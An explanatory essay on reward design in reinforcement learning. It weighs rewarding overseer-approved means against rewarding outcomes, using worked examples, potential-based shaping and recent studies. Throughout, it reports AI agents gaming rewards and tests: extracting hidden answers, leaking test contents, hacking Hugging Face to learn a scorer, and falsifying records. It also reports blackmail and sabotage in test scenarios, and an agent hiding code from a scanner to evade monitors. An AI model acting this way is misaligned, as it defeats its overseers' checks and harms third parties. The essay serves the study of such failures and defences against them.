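# Safety arguments for rewarding approved means instead of outcomes

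## The rule that reward should say what to achieve, not how

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest numerical score. Engineers have used it to build programs that play chess and Go, to control robots, and to adjust the answers of large language models. The usual advice for designing the score is to measure results and leave the method to the system. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, think this advice becomes dangerous once systems are very capable. They would instead score each of a system's acts by whether a human judge approves of it beforehand.

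### Learning from reward

As an example, a wheeled robot has to fetch a cup from a shelf at one end of a corridor and bring it to a desk at the other end. The corridor has four positions. The robot's control program is the *agent*, and everything outside the program is the *environment*, which by convention includes the robot's own wheels and gripper. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, and selects an *action*. Here the state is the robot's position and whether the gripper holds the cup, and the possible actions are to roll left, roll right, grasp or let go. An *episode* is one complete attempt, which starts with the robot at the desk with an empty gripper and ends when the cup is on the desk. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in every state, and learning means changing that rule.

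After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*. Suppose the designer sets it at 1 for the step that puts the cup on the desk and at 0 for every other step. Taken one at a time, such rewards are a poor guide, since rolling towards the shelf earns nothing even though no delivery can happen without it. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

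$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number from 0 to 1. The quickest delivery takes eight actions: three rolls, a grasp, three rolls back and a release. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return from the start is $0.9^7$, or about 0.48. A robot that takes four extra steps gets $0.9^{11}$, or about 0.31, so training favours the quicker delivery. With $\gamma = 1$, both would get 1, and training would not favour either. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. The agent is then "myopic", and in this corridor it would never learn to set out for the shelf, because the first seven actions of a delivery earn no immediate reward.

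The last term is the *value function*, which gives the expected return from each state if the agent keeps to a particular policy. When the robot stands at the shelf with the cup in its gripper, four actions remain, so the value is $0.9^3$, about 0.73. If the cup slips and breaks on one journey in ten, ending the episode with no reward, the value drops to about 0.66. The robot learns to roll towards the shelf because doing so leads to a state with a higher value, and that higher value comes from a delivery several steps later. In this way, an *outcome reward*, a training signal computed from the result alone, also shapes the *means* (the acts, intermediate steps or reasoning by which the agent reaches the result) without the designer having to describe them.

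### The maxim and the case for it

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that designers should use the reward signal to tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". Their example is chess, where the natural rewards are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. A designer who knows some chess might also want to reward capturing the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. But an agent rewarded for captures might find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game.

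The corridor robot can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the designer grows impatient with slow learning and adds a reward of 0.5 for every grasp of the cup, since grasping is a step towards delivery. Starting from the shelf, grasping the cup and delivering it now brings a return of about 1.16. Grasping it and putting it back forever brings about 2.63, so the best policy under the new reward is never to deliver the cup.

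Sutton and Barto recommend putting the designer's know-how into the agent's initial policy or initial value function, for example as a first guess that states near the shelf are promising. Experience can correct a bad first guess but not a bad reward, because the reward defines what counts as success. Their rule is narrower than the slogan suggests. In their examples, a can-collecting robot loses reward when it bumps into things, and a robot arm loses a little for jerky motion. A designer who wants smooth motion for its own sake is still describing something to achieve. The rule excludes rewarding a grasp on the grounds that grasps tend to lead to deliveries.

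One good reason to obey the rule is that designers often misjudge which means work, or what behavior rewarding them will produce, even when the task is tiny. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 expert practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, thirst comes back at random, and the true score is the number of time steps without hunger. 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. One such mistake is to give the agent as much reward for being hungry but not thirsty as for being neither, in which case the best policy is to go to the water and keep drinking. The experts tended to use reward to rate how good each step was, whereas the algorithm adds up the rewards across steps.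 Since it is clear in this task that the agent must drink and then eat, the study is evidence of errors in setting rewards more than of ignorance about what works. But if designers can make such errors in a task this simple, they have little reason for confidence in one where nobody is sure which steps matter.

The other reason is that an agent rewarded for results can find better means than its designers would have thought to reward. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) recounts how MuZero, a reinforcement learning program, reached expert-level play at Go, chess and shogi without human games to copy, domain knowledge or hard-coded rules. Training adjusts all of MuZero's networks together to increase expected reward, so even the part that looks like a model of the game need not represent anything a person would recognise. Move 37 in the second game between an earlier program, AlphaGo, and the Go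 grandmaster Lee Sedol baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. Rewarding AlphaGo for moves that experts endorse would have trained it away from that move. Ought, a research organisation that argues against outcome-based training, concedes that the history of machine learning favours it, because systems trained end to end replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing, and the structured ones are now much worse. But much of that record comes from training on labelled examples or plain text, not from reward, so it supports optimising for results in general better than it supports the rule about reward.

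Practitioners follow this rule less strictly than the textbook states it. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Rewards that register only final success are rare because agents learn from them so slowly. An agent that never happens to make a delivery gets no reward to learn from. Small rewards for intermediate steps can help. In a version of the same food-and-water world, Barto himself, with Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis, found in 2009 that the best-performing reward function penalized hunger slightly less when the agent was not also thirsty, which amounts to a small bonus for drinking. Some ways of constructing such bonuses provably leave the best policy unchanged, but designers who add them by intuition usually have no such guarantee. The rule is best read as a sound warning about where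 errors creep in.

### Reward hacking and the opposite advice

The maxim works well in chess and Go because winning is exactly what the designer wants, and the rules define it precisely. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes this point about Move 37, arguing that a baffling strategy that earns high reward in Go is a good strategy because the reward is right. Where the reward may be wrong, an agent that scores highly with a baffling strategy may have discovered something people had missed, or it may have reached situations where the score no longer tracks what anybody wanted, and people cannot always tell which has happened.

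The second possibility is *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward by behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. If the reward depends on a camera above the desk detecting the cup, a robot can earn the full return by sliding a photograph of a cup under the lens. In a real case, language models trained on human ratings of their answers can become sycophantic, telling users what they probably want to hear, because raters reward it. In their last chapter, Sutton and Barto remark that agents find unexpected ways to obtain reward, some useful and some dangerous, and that designers will not know how closely an agent fulfils their wishes until it has finished learning. They recommend designing the reward with care, especially when people will have no chance to vet the agent's actions.

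The opposite camp proposes vetting the actions. It gives the central role to an *overseer*, meaning the person, group or AI-assisted process whose judgment supplies the training signal. (Farquhar and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any source of reward.) The robot that grasps and releases the cup forever is hacking a fixed bonus for means, so rewarding means is no protection in itself. But a human overseer rating each act as it came up would presumably approve of the first grasp and object to the second. The camp's hope depends on that difference, and on the overseer giving the rating before the results are in, so that a trick that only looks good afterwards cannot earn a reward.

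In 2014, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an agent should choose each action by estimating how highly its overseer would rate that action after long consideration, rather than by working out what best serves a goal. In 2022, Ought argued for building AI systems from steps that people understand and supervising those steps directly, instead of training the whole system on its final results. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed training an agent only on the reward for its next step, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later.

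These proposals are related. According to the forum essay *Thoughts on process based supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky cited Ought's post when he took up the idea but said he got it mainly from Christiano. A January 2025 update to the essay adds that the idea is now also known by the name of DeepMind's method. Ought's post thanks Christiano for discussions. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion independently.

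All of them give up some performance. Farquhar and colleagues observe that a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous Move 37 was, and an agent rewarded only for actions whose benefit its overseer understands has no incentive to learn such moves. In Go, this only makes the agent weaker, because rewarding the outcome caused no problem. For a system that manages a company's money or writes the tests for its own software, the moves overseers don't understand may include the ones they would most want to prevent. When, if ever, is it safer to reward approved means than outcomes, and how much useful performance does the system lose as a result?

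## The safety argument, and its premises about outcome measures

The proposed alternative to outcome reward is *advance approval*, the rating that an overseer gives an act before seeing its consequences and without using them. The argument for preferring it has five premises:

1. In open-ended tasks, every measurable outcome is an imperfect stand-in for what people want.
2. A capable agent trained on outcomes finds means that nobody foresaw, and some of them score well only because the measure is wrong.
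3. Training on advance approval alone gives an agent no incentive to use means whose point the overseer cannot see.
4. Acts that the overseer approves of are rarely seriously harmful.
5. The safety gained is worth the ability lost.

If all five premises are true, the designers of a capable agent should train it on advance approval and leave the results out of its reward.

Farquhar and colleagues argue for most of this, though with more reservations about the later premises. They support premise 3 by pointing out that an agent gets no extra approval for an opaque plan and probably has to give something up to carry it out. For premise 4 they offer only what they call a pragmatic argument, that they expect bad behaviour within a single step to be easier to catch than a scheme spread over several. They do not accept premise 5 for the AI systems of 2025, which they thought could do too little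 harm to justify the loss of performance. Someone could therefore accept premises 1 to 4 and still train today's systems on outcomes.

### Four plans for fewer complaints

Suppose an internet provider puts an AI agent in charge of customer service and rewards it for reducing the number of complaints. The agent considers four plans. Plan A moves staff to the busiest hours, as the company has done before. Plan B restarts some routers at odd times of night, which happens to prevent a fault that no engineer has diagnosed. Plan C changes the address check on the complaints form, which then rejects most customers who try to complain. Plan D sends every customer an attractive booklet on fixing a slow connection, which few will read.

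| Plan | Measured result | True value | Advance estimate | Training signal that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar | 6 | 6 | 6 | Imitation of the staff |
| B: novel and good | 10 | 10 | 4 | A perfect measure |
| C: novel, corrupts the measure | 12 | −20 | 1 | Outcome reward |
| D: plausible but weak | 3 | 2 | 7 | Advance approval |

The measured result is the reward based on the number of complaints. The true value is how much the company would value the plan if it knew everything about it, and the advance estimate is an overseer's forecast from a description of the plan. Outcome reward favours plan C, which leaves customers with no connection and no way to report the problem, while advance approval favours the booklet, which does a little good.

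The overseer gives plan C a 1 without suspecting anything, because a new address check looks like routine maintenance and the overseer sees no reason why it would reduce complaints. This illustrates premise 3, since the overseer only has to see no particular good in plan C to keep the agent away from it, and doesn't have to recognise the harm. Unfortunately, the overseer also can't see why restarting routers at night would help, so the agent avoids plan B too.

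In this example, imitation would get the company a 6, and approval does worse only because the overseer overrates the booklet. If the overseer had given plan D an estimate of 5, approval would favour plan A, as imitation does. If the overseer had seen the merit of plan B on reading it, approval would get the full 10, which imitation could not do because the staff never thought of plan B.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often an agent would find something like plan C. Say it does so with probability $p$, and otherwise settles on plan B. The expected true value of training on outcomes is then

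$$10(1-p) - 20p = 10 - 30p$$

Advance approval yields 2 in either case, so outcome reward has the higher expected value when $p$ is below 8/30, or about 27%. If plan C did ten times as much damage, with a true value of −200, the threshold would drop to 8/210, or about 4%. Someone who thinks that agents rarely find such plans, or that the plans do little damage, has good reason to reject premise 5.

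### How wrong the measures are

Taken literally, premise 1 is hard to deny but doesn't prove much. A complaint count leaves out many things the company cares about, such as whether its engineers enjoy their work. But the omission does no harm unless some plan available to the agent lowers complaints at the engineers' expense. The argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that agents have plans available that score well on the measure but harm something it leaves out.

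Premise 1 also applies to advance approval, which is one person's imperfect forecast. In the table, the overseer's estimate is wrong about three of the four plans, while the complaint count is wrong about only two. So the case for approval can't rest on accuracy. Approval does better in the example because its mistakes do less harm. The overseer wastes money on a booklet, whereas the complaint count gives its highest score to a disastrous plan.

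The gap between an outcome measure and what people want varies by task. Farquhar and colleagues note that even in the video game StarCraft, where winning is fairly well defined, people may take for granted some limit on a player's actions per minute. Conversation and general computer use are so much messier that designers struggle to write any reward that matches their intention.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, could not get a reliable score for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, even though software should be among the easier cases because a program either passes its tests or fails them. METR reports a *time horizon*, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) at which a model succeeds half the time. METR usually counts any attempt at cheating as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval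 5 to 40). Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The interval was so wide because this removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem within the rules. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others it packed code into its trial submissions that revealed what the hidden tests contained. METR detected more of this from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had run with the same basic software, though it adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. It doesn't consider any of the three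 figures robust. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that this led to no change in its conclusions.)

METR could not tell from the final score whether a model could do eleven hours of work or hundreds, so it had to look at the means the model used. A time horizon is an evaluation, not a training reward, but developers who reward a model for passing tests face the same problem.

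Its tasks are probably not unusually easy to exploit. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found exploitable scoring in over 15% of the tasks across five major benchmarks for command-line agents. This is good evidence for the stronger version of premise 1, at least where nobody has made a special effort to prevent such exploits.

### Whether agents find the errors

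Desai and colleagues did make that effort, and then counted how often agents still tried to cheat. They built a benchmark of 20 large software projects, such as writing a C compiler or a working copy of the chat program Slack, and estimate that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of model and supporting software five times on every project, for 1,300 runs in all. They then scored how suspicious the record of each run looked, with the help of a language model as judge.

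In 13.8% of the runs, the agent appeared to start an exploit, such as by probing the scorer or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, it submitted work that contained a deliberate way around the scorer. None of those 132 runs earned any reward. Among the models with 200 runs each, GPT-5.5 submitted such work 26% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.5%. Both are strong models, so capability alone doesn't explain this kind of cheating. Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, since the audit misses tricks that leave no trace. Some exploits may also have earned reward undetected, because a trick that fooled both the scorer and the audit would have passed for honest work.

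These agents tried fairly recognisable shortcuts. A better example of means that nobody foresaw comes from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members co-wrote, traces the attack to the scoring of the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they looked for a general way to trick the automatic scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Someone writing a reward for passing a security test would be unlikely to think of ruling out an attack on another company. But the investigation did not cover how the behaviour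 arose in training, so the incident doesn't show that outcome reward produced it.

Another developer, Anthropic, did look for a cause in training when it examined incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to be simulated. It found two faults: the models pursued the task recklessly, and their reasoning was biased, in that they explained away signs that they were on the real internet. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning. The biased reasoning did not become more frequent over the course of reinforcement learning, which is some evidence against the idea that the rewards taught it. Outcome rewards seem more likely to teach recklessness, but the search for a root cause concerned the biased reasoning.

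Controlled experiments give firmer evidence about the cause. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems and rewarded it for passing tests. The model's own code could redefine the function that ran those tests. Nobody told the model about this loophole or trained it beforehand to exploit it, but it learned to do so in every run on the standard set of problems. When the researchers closed the loophole, the same training made the model better at programming. On an easier set of problems, the model learned the hack in only 60% of runs, presumably because honest solutions earned reward often enough to be reinforced instead.

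The evidence for premise 2 strongly supports the claim that agents learn to exploit a faulty measure, although researchers who showed outcome reward teaching a hack knew about the loophole in advance. The evidence that the most alarming surprises also come from rewarding a faulty measure is more circumstantial, because investigators did not trace the unexpected behaviour back to the reward.

Premise 2 would matter more if learning to cheat on one task also made a model behave worse in other settings. Researchers at Anthropic reported this effect in November 2025. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

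Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in another model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, along with hints about how to get past the tests. They then put the model in invented scenarios where it could, for instance, use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it, or frame a colleague to increase its own influence. Misbehaviour in these scenarios rose as the model learned to hack, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. The internet provider's agent, if rewarded for plan C, might likewise become less trustworthy in jobs unrelated to complaints, and the −20 would then understate the damage.

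The same experiment offers a way to limit that damage while still rewarding outcomes. When the training instructions described hacking as acceptable in this case, the model still learned to hack but scored about as well in the scenarios as models that had never learned to. The remedy is somewhat fragile. Training the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents with a similar message failed, and left the hacking models worse than untreated ones. Another group, using its own models, found no measurable benefit even from the instructions. Where the instructions do work, the model still hacks, so the company would still have a broken complaints form.

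### Catching hacks and repairing the measure

The obvious objection to the whole argument is that designers can fix a bad measure and keep the agent's inventiveness. According to Farquhar and colleagues, developers currently deal with most reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward so that the bad behaviour no longer scores well. If an engineer at the internet provider discovers what the new address check does, the company can count rejected forms as complaints. Plan C then loses its high score, and outcome reward favours plan B, the best of the four, which the agent would never have found under advance approval.

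Detection does not have to be perfect either. Suppose a monitor catches plan C with probability $d$, the company cancels the reward when it does, and the monitor never flags an honest plan. The expected reward for plan C is then $12(1-d)$, which is less than plan B's 10 when $d$ exceeds 1/6. A monitor that misses four in five attempts would therefore be enough, provided that it misses them at random.

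Wong and colleagues tested this by simulating a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. They calculate that hacking had an expected reward of 0.8 under this monitor, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt at the problem. Even a simulated monitor that was right only 70% of the time matched or outperformed the real monitors they tried, although the real ones were at least as accurate before training began.

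The real monitors were either another language model acting as judge or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. When the researchers simply penalised every answer that a monitor flagged, the model still learned to hack in most runs, because the monitors' errors followed patterns it could exploit.

The researchers then applied what they had learned to two other settings. In one, the model answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis. The suggestion was wrong half the time, and the model received half the full reward for agreeing with a wrong one. In the other, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. For these settings, the researchers made the monitors flag answers more readily, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. When using the probe, they removed flagged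 answers from the training data instead of penalising them.

In the medical setting, the improved judge reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses by 23.2%, to the rate of a model trained without the faulty reward, and performance did not fall. In the biographies, it reduced hacking by 86.2%, while the simple version had not reduced it at all. The improved probe did almost as well as the judge on the medical questions but reduced hacking in the biographies by only 9%.

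These results are encouraging for detect-and-repair, though they come from one small model and from loopholes the researchers knew about and could label. Wong and colleagues also stress that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance. If that holds for larger systems, fully removing hacking through detect-and-repair would also reduce capability, and the capability lost to advance approval should be compared with that loss.

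SWE-Marathon shows what repair can achieve before an agent starts work. Desai and colleagues had an adversarial agent search each proposed task for ways to pass without doing the job, and they revised the task if it found one. They also restricted network access while the agents worked, and on some tasks an AI judge tried out the finished product. These defences stopped all 132 exploits they identified.

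That is a better record than most critics of outcome reward would have predicted, but specialists had to do a lot of work to secure just 20 tasks, all of which had human-written reference solutions. The agents also weren't learning from their failures. In training, a model makes many more attempts, and each success makes the next more likely. Even Wong and colleagues' small coding experiment involved around 100,000 answers per run. Anthropic is fixing and removing training environments that reward misbehaviour, and it reports that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

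Farquhar and colleagues reply that patching only works when somebody can detect the bad behaviour. They imagine a company that trains an agent to make money, and the agent discovers that it can do so by sending out ransomware. The company hadn't foreseen this, but its scanner for outgoing code catches the agent. If the company then penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under advance approval the agent would have no reason to learn this, even if the overseer has never thought about scanners, because compressing the code doesn't make it look more useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues compare penalties from a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which kills most of the bacteria but leaves the resistant ones.

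The Hugging Face agents' behavior fits this worry. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check their records for signs of cheating, and many looked for ways to falsify those records.

Success at detection is also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to hide it. A company that penalises every hack it finds will see fewer hacks whether the agent has stopped hacking or has become better at avoiding detection, so a fall in detected hacks does not show that the agent has stopped.

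For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues nonetheless advise developers to improve their monitoring before resorting to training on approval, unless even rare disguised failures are intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

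## Three choices behind the phrase "rewarding the means"

A developer who wants to reward an agent's means has to decide what to judge, how much the judge may know about the consequences, and how many earlier steps should get credit for each reward. The safety argument depends more on the last two choices than on the first, although people often talk as if choosing to judge steps settled the others.

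Even specialists misunderstand each other's use of these terms. *Thoughts on process based supervision* opens with its writer admitting to having misread what Karnofsky meant by "process-based supervision", a mistake that took a 7,000-word comment thread to clear up. Published definitions differ too. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, outcome supervision means feedback on a final result, and process supervision means feedback on each step of a model's written reasoning. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes outcome supervision as adjusting the parts of a system according to one overall signal. Suppose a teacher grades every line of a model's twenty-line proof, and training adjusts line one to raise the total of all twenty grades. This is process supervision under OpenAI's definition, but it could well count as outcome supervision under Ought's.

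### What the judge sees, and where the credit goes

The internet provider's overseer could judge the final result (the number of complaints after a month), the outward act (the new address check) or the written reasoning (the agent's notes on why it wants the check). These can lead to different verdicts. The notes might show that the agent plans to block complaints, which nobody would spot from the code alone, or they might give an innocent reason for the same code.

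A training method can reward each step separately and still base those rewards on outcomes, instead of judging the steps in advance. *TRCA* (2026), a paper on training language model agents for long tasks, describes automatic methods that score a step by having a model continue the task from that point many times. Other methods wait until the whole attempt is over, then estimate what each step contributed.

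*Hindsight feedback* means rating an act after seeing its consequences, which may be real or simulated. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated consequences to train chatbots that advise shoppers. A simulated shopper takes the advice and picks a product, and a language model works out whether the product meets the shopper's needs. The evaluator then chooses the better of two conversations. Liang and colleagues think this gives a chatbot less incentive to mislead people than an immediate rating does, whereas Farquhar and colleagues expect advance ratings to be safer for future superhuman systems.

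The remaining choice is the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps, including the current one, whose rewards count when training adjusts the current step. A full horizon covers the whole episode. *Myopic training* uses a horizon of one step, which has the same effect as setting $\gamma = 0$ for the corridor robot: no later reward affects the current act. The common methods combine the three choices like this:

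| Method | What training scores | What the judge knows | How far credit travels back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outcome training | The final result | The result | To every earlier step |
| Step rewards with full-horizon training | Each act or line of reasoning, often with the final result added | Varies: some methods score steps in advance, others from outcomes | To every earlier step |
| Myopic training with advance approval | Each act | The act and the situation, but not the consequences | No further than the current step |
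| Hindsight feedback | An act or a whole conversation | Real or simulated consequences | Varies |
| Imitation | How closely each act matches a demonstrator's | Nobody rates the act | No further than the current step |

An action's result can affect how training reinforces that action in two ways. The result can influence the judge's rating, or training can credit the action with later rewards. Myopic training with advance approval prevents both. With hindsight feedback, the result can still influence the rating, even when the horizon is a single step. Training with advance approval and a full horizon still credits actions with later rewards, so an agent could learn to use its early steps to make later approvals easier to win.

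Imitation also closes both, but it gives the agent no incentive to do better than the person it copies. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement on an expert, while myopic training gives one step of improvement when the approval comes from the expert's own expectations.

### Step rewards that leave the goal alone

Reinforcement learning researchers used step rewards, mainly to speed up learning, long before anyone proposed them for safety. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a failure from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point.

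Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which step rewards can never cause this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which can express how promising the state looks. When the agent takes action $a$ and moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

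The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state, and has to pay the gain back if it returns.

This fixes the corridor robot that learned to grasp the cup and put it back forever for a bonus of 0.5 per grasp. The potential can be 0.5 while the gripper holds the cup and 0 otherwise, including once the cup is on the desk. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a grasp earns $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Putting the cup back one step later earns $-0.5$, which is discounted to $-0.45$, so the cycle earns nothing overall. Grasping the cup and delivering it earns $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, the same as without a bonus.

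The same cancellation happens on every path. The potential of each state along the way enters the return twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent is already in $s_0$ when it chooses, so the same amount is subtracted from every option's return and the best option stays the best. Klassen gives the result for single actions. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the extra rewards change it to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, and the amount subtracted does not depend on the action. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward,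 apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

All of this holds even if the potential is inaccurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it uses an AI model to judge how close a state is to the goal, since wrong judgments don't change which policies are best. That is attractive to an engineer who trusts the outcome reward, but it also means that even accurate judgments can't correct an outcome reward that is flawed.

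Suppose the internet provider uses its overseer's advance estimates as potentials. The agent starts from a potential of 0, picks a plan in one step and sees the complaint figures in the next, with no discounting. Plan C, which breaks the complaints form, earns 1 when the agent picks it and $12 - 1 = 11$ when the figures arrive, for a total of 12. Plan D, the booklet, earns 7 and then $3 - 7 = -4$, for a total of 3. The overseer's estimates cancel out of the totals, so the agent still prefers plan C. If the company used the same rewards with a horizon of one step, the agent would prefer plan D, which earns 7 in that step while plan C earns 1.

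The theorem concerns the best policy under the reward, but training may never reach that policy. As *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out, a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily and steer exploration away from productive states. The overseer's low estimate might therefore keep the agent away from plan C for a long time, perhaps until training ends. I don't expect that protection to last as agents get better at exploring.

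Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with different value estimates. Approval given in this form is therefore only a first guess about value. Sutton and Barto would also put a designer's knowledge in the initial value estimates.

Much of the recent research on step rewards for language model agents is meant to leave the goal unchanged. *TACO* (2026) checks whether an agent could answer correctly before and after it uses a tool, and rewards the difference, so the step's reward comes from an outcome measure. *HarnessMDP* (2026) warns that rewarding particular action patterns can change which policy is best, and its experiments reward only the quality of the finished task. *My FAULT* (2026) gives credit to individual steps but keeps the final reward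 as the trusted signal, noting that learned step rewards invite reward hacking. These methods are sensible ways to make an agent better at earning a reward its designers trust. If the reward were the complaint count, they would probably help the agent find plan C sooner.

### When step rewards change the choice

Many step rewards do not have the potential-based form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which path an agent prefers, and a bonus on every step can encourage the agent to prolong the task. To tell whether a particular set of step rewards changes the agent's choice, one has to compare total rewards.

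Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state the exact condition. Take any history $h$ of what the agent has done and seen so far. Let $\mathcal{A}_{S}^*(h)$ be the set of next actions that allow the highest expected total of step rewards from there on, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}^*(h)$ the set that allows the highest expected outcome reward. Behaviour that is best for the step rewards is always best for the outcome too if and only if

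$$\mathcal{A}_{S}^*(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}^*(h) \quad \text{at every history } h$$

The two kinds of reward don't need to agree numerically, and a step reward can look odd on its own. All that matters is which action has the highest total of the rewards that training counts.

For example, an agent has two steps to repair a customer's connection and earns an outcome reward of 1 if the connection works at the end. It can restart the router, which fixes 30% of faults, and then try a standard repair, which fixes another 30%. Or it can run a diagnostic test, which fixes nothing but lets it choose the right repair and fix 90%. The expected outcome rewards are 0.6 for restarting and 0.9 for testing. Now give the agent a step reward equal to the share of faults fixed at each step, and let $\beta$ be the weight that training puts on the second step's reward when it adjusts the first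 action:

$$\text{restart: } 0.3 + 0.3\beta \qquad\qquad \text{test: } 0 + 0.9\beta$$

With $\beta = 1$, restarting the router totals 0.6 and running the test totals 0.9, so the agent runs the test. With $\beta = 0$, the totals are 0.3 and 0, so it restarts the router. The order reverses at $\beta = 0.5$, although the step rewards never change.

Wu and colleagues ran an experiment much like this. Their agent had to guess a hidden target and could first consult tools at a penalty, in a task small enough to compute the best policy exactly. They kept the scoring of steps fixed and varied only how much later rewards counted. With a weight of 0, the step rewards favoured a rule that looks one step ahead, and with a weight of 1 they favoured full planning. The trained models' choices switched from mostly matching the one-step rule to mostly matching the planner at a weight between 0.5 and 0.7.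 Violations of the ordering condition disappeared from the test histories between 0.90 and 0.95. A small pretrained language model, given descriptions of the tools in ordinary language, showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and one-step rewards. The experiment is good evidence that the horizon matters, but weak evidence about how human or learned judges would do, because the tasks were simple and the researchers wrote the scoring rule by hand.

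Wu and colleagues treat a violation of the ordering condition as a defect, and in the router example it plainly is one. The safety argument, however, depends on such violations. Approval keeps the agent away from plan C because the overseer's advance estimates rank the provider's four plans in exactly the opposite order from the complaint count. If both had favoured the same plan, the agent would have broken the complaints form under either. A design serves the safety argument only if it can make an agent decline a path that scores higher on the outcome measure, though the loss of plan B shows that this isn't enough to make the design good.

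Step rewards can sometimes do this even when the outcome reward stays in the total. If the company adds each advance estimate to the measured result without subtracting it later, plans A to D score 12, 14, 13 and 10. The agent picks plan B, a better choice than either signal would produce alone. But plan B wins by only one point. If plan C suppressed a few more complaints and measured 14 instead of 12, its total of 15 would beat plan B. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that step rewards cannot change the choice if they shift every action's total by less than half the gap between the best outcome and the next best. An overseer's ratings usually have a maximum, so they may be too small to change the choice if corrupting a measure can raise an agent's score without limit.

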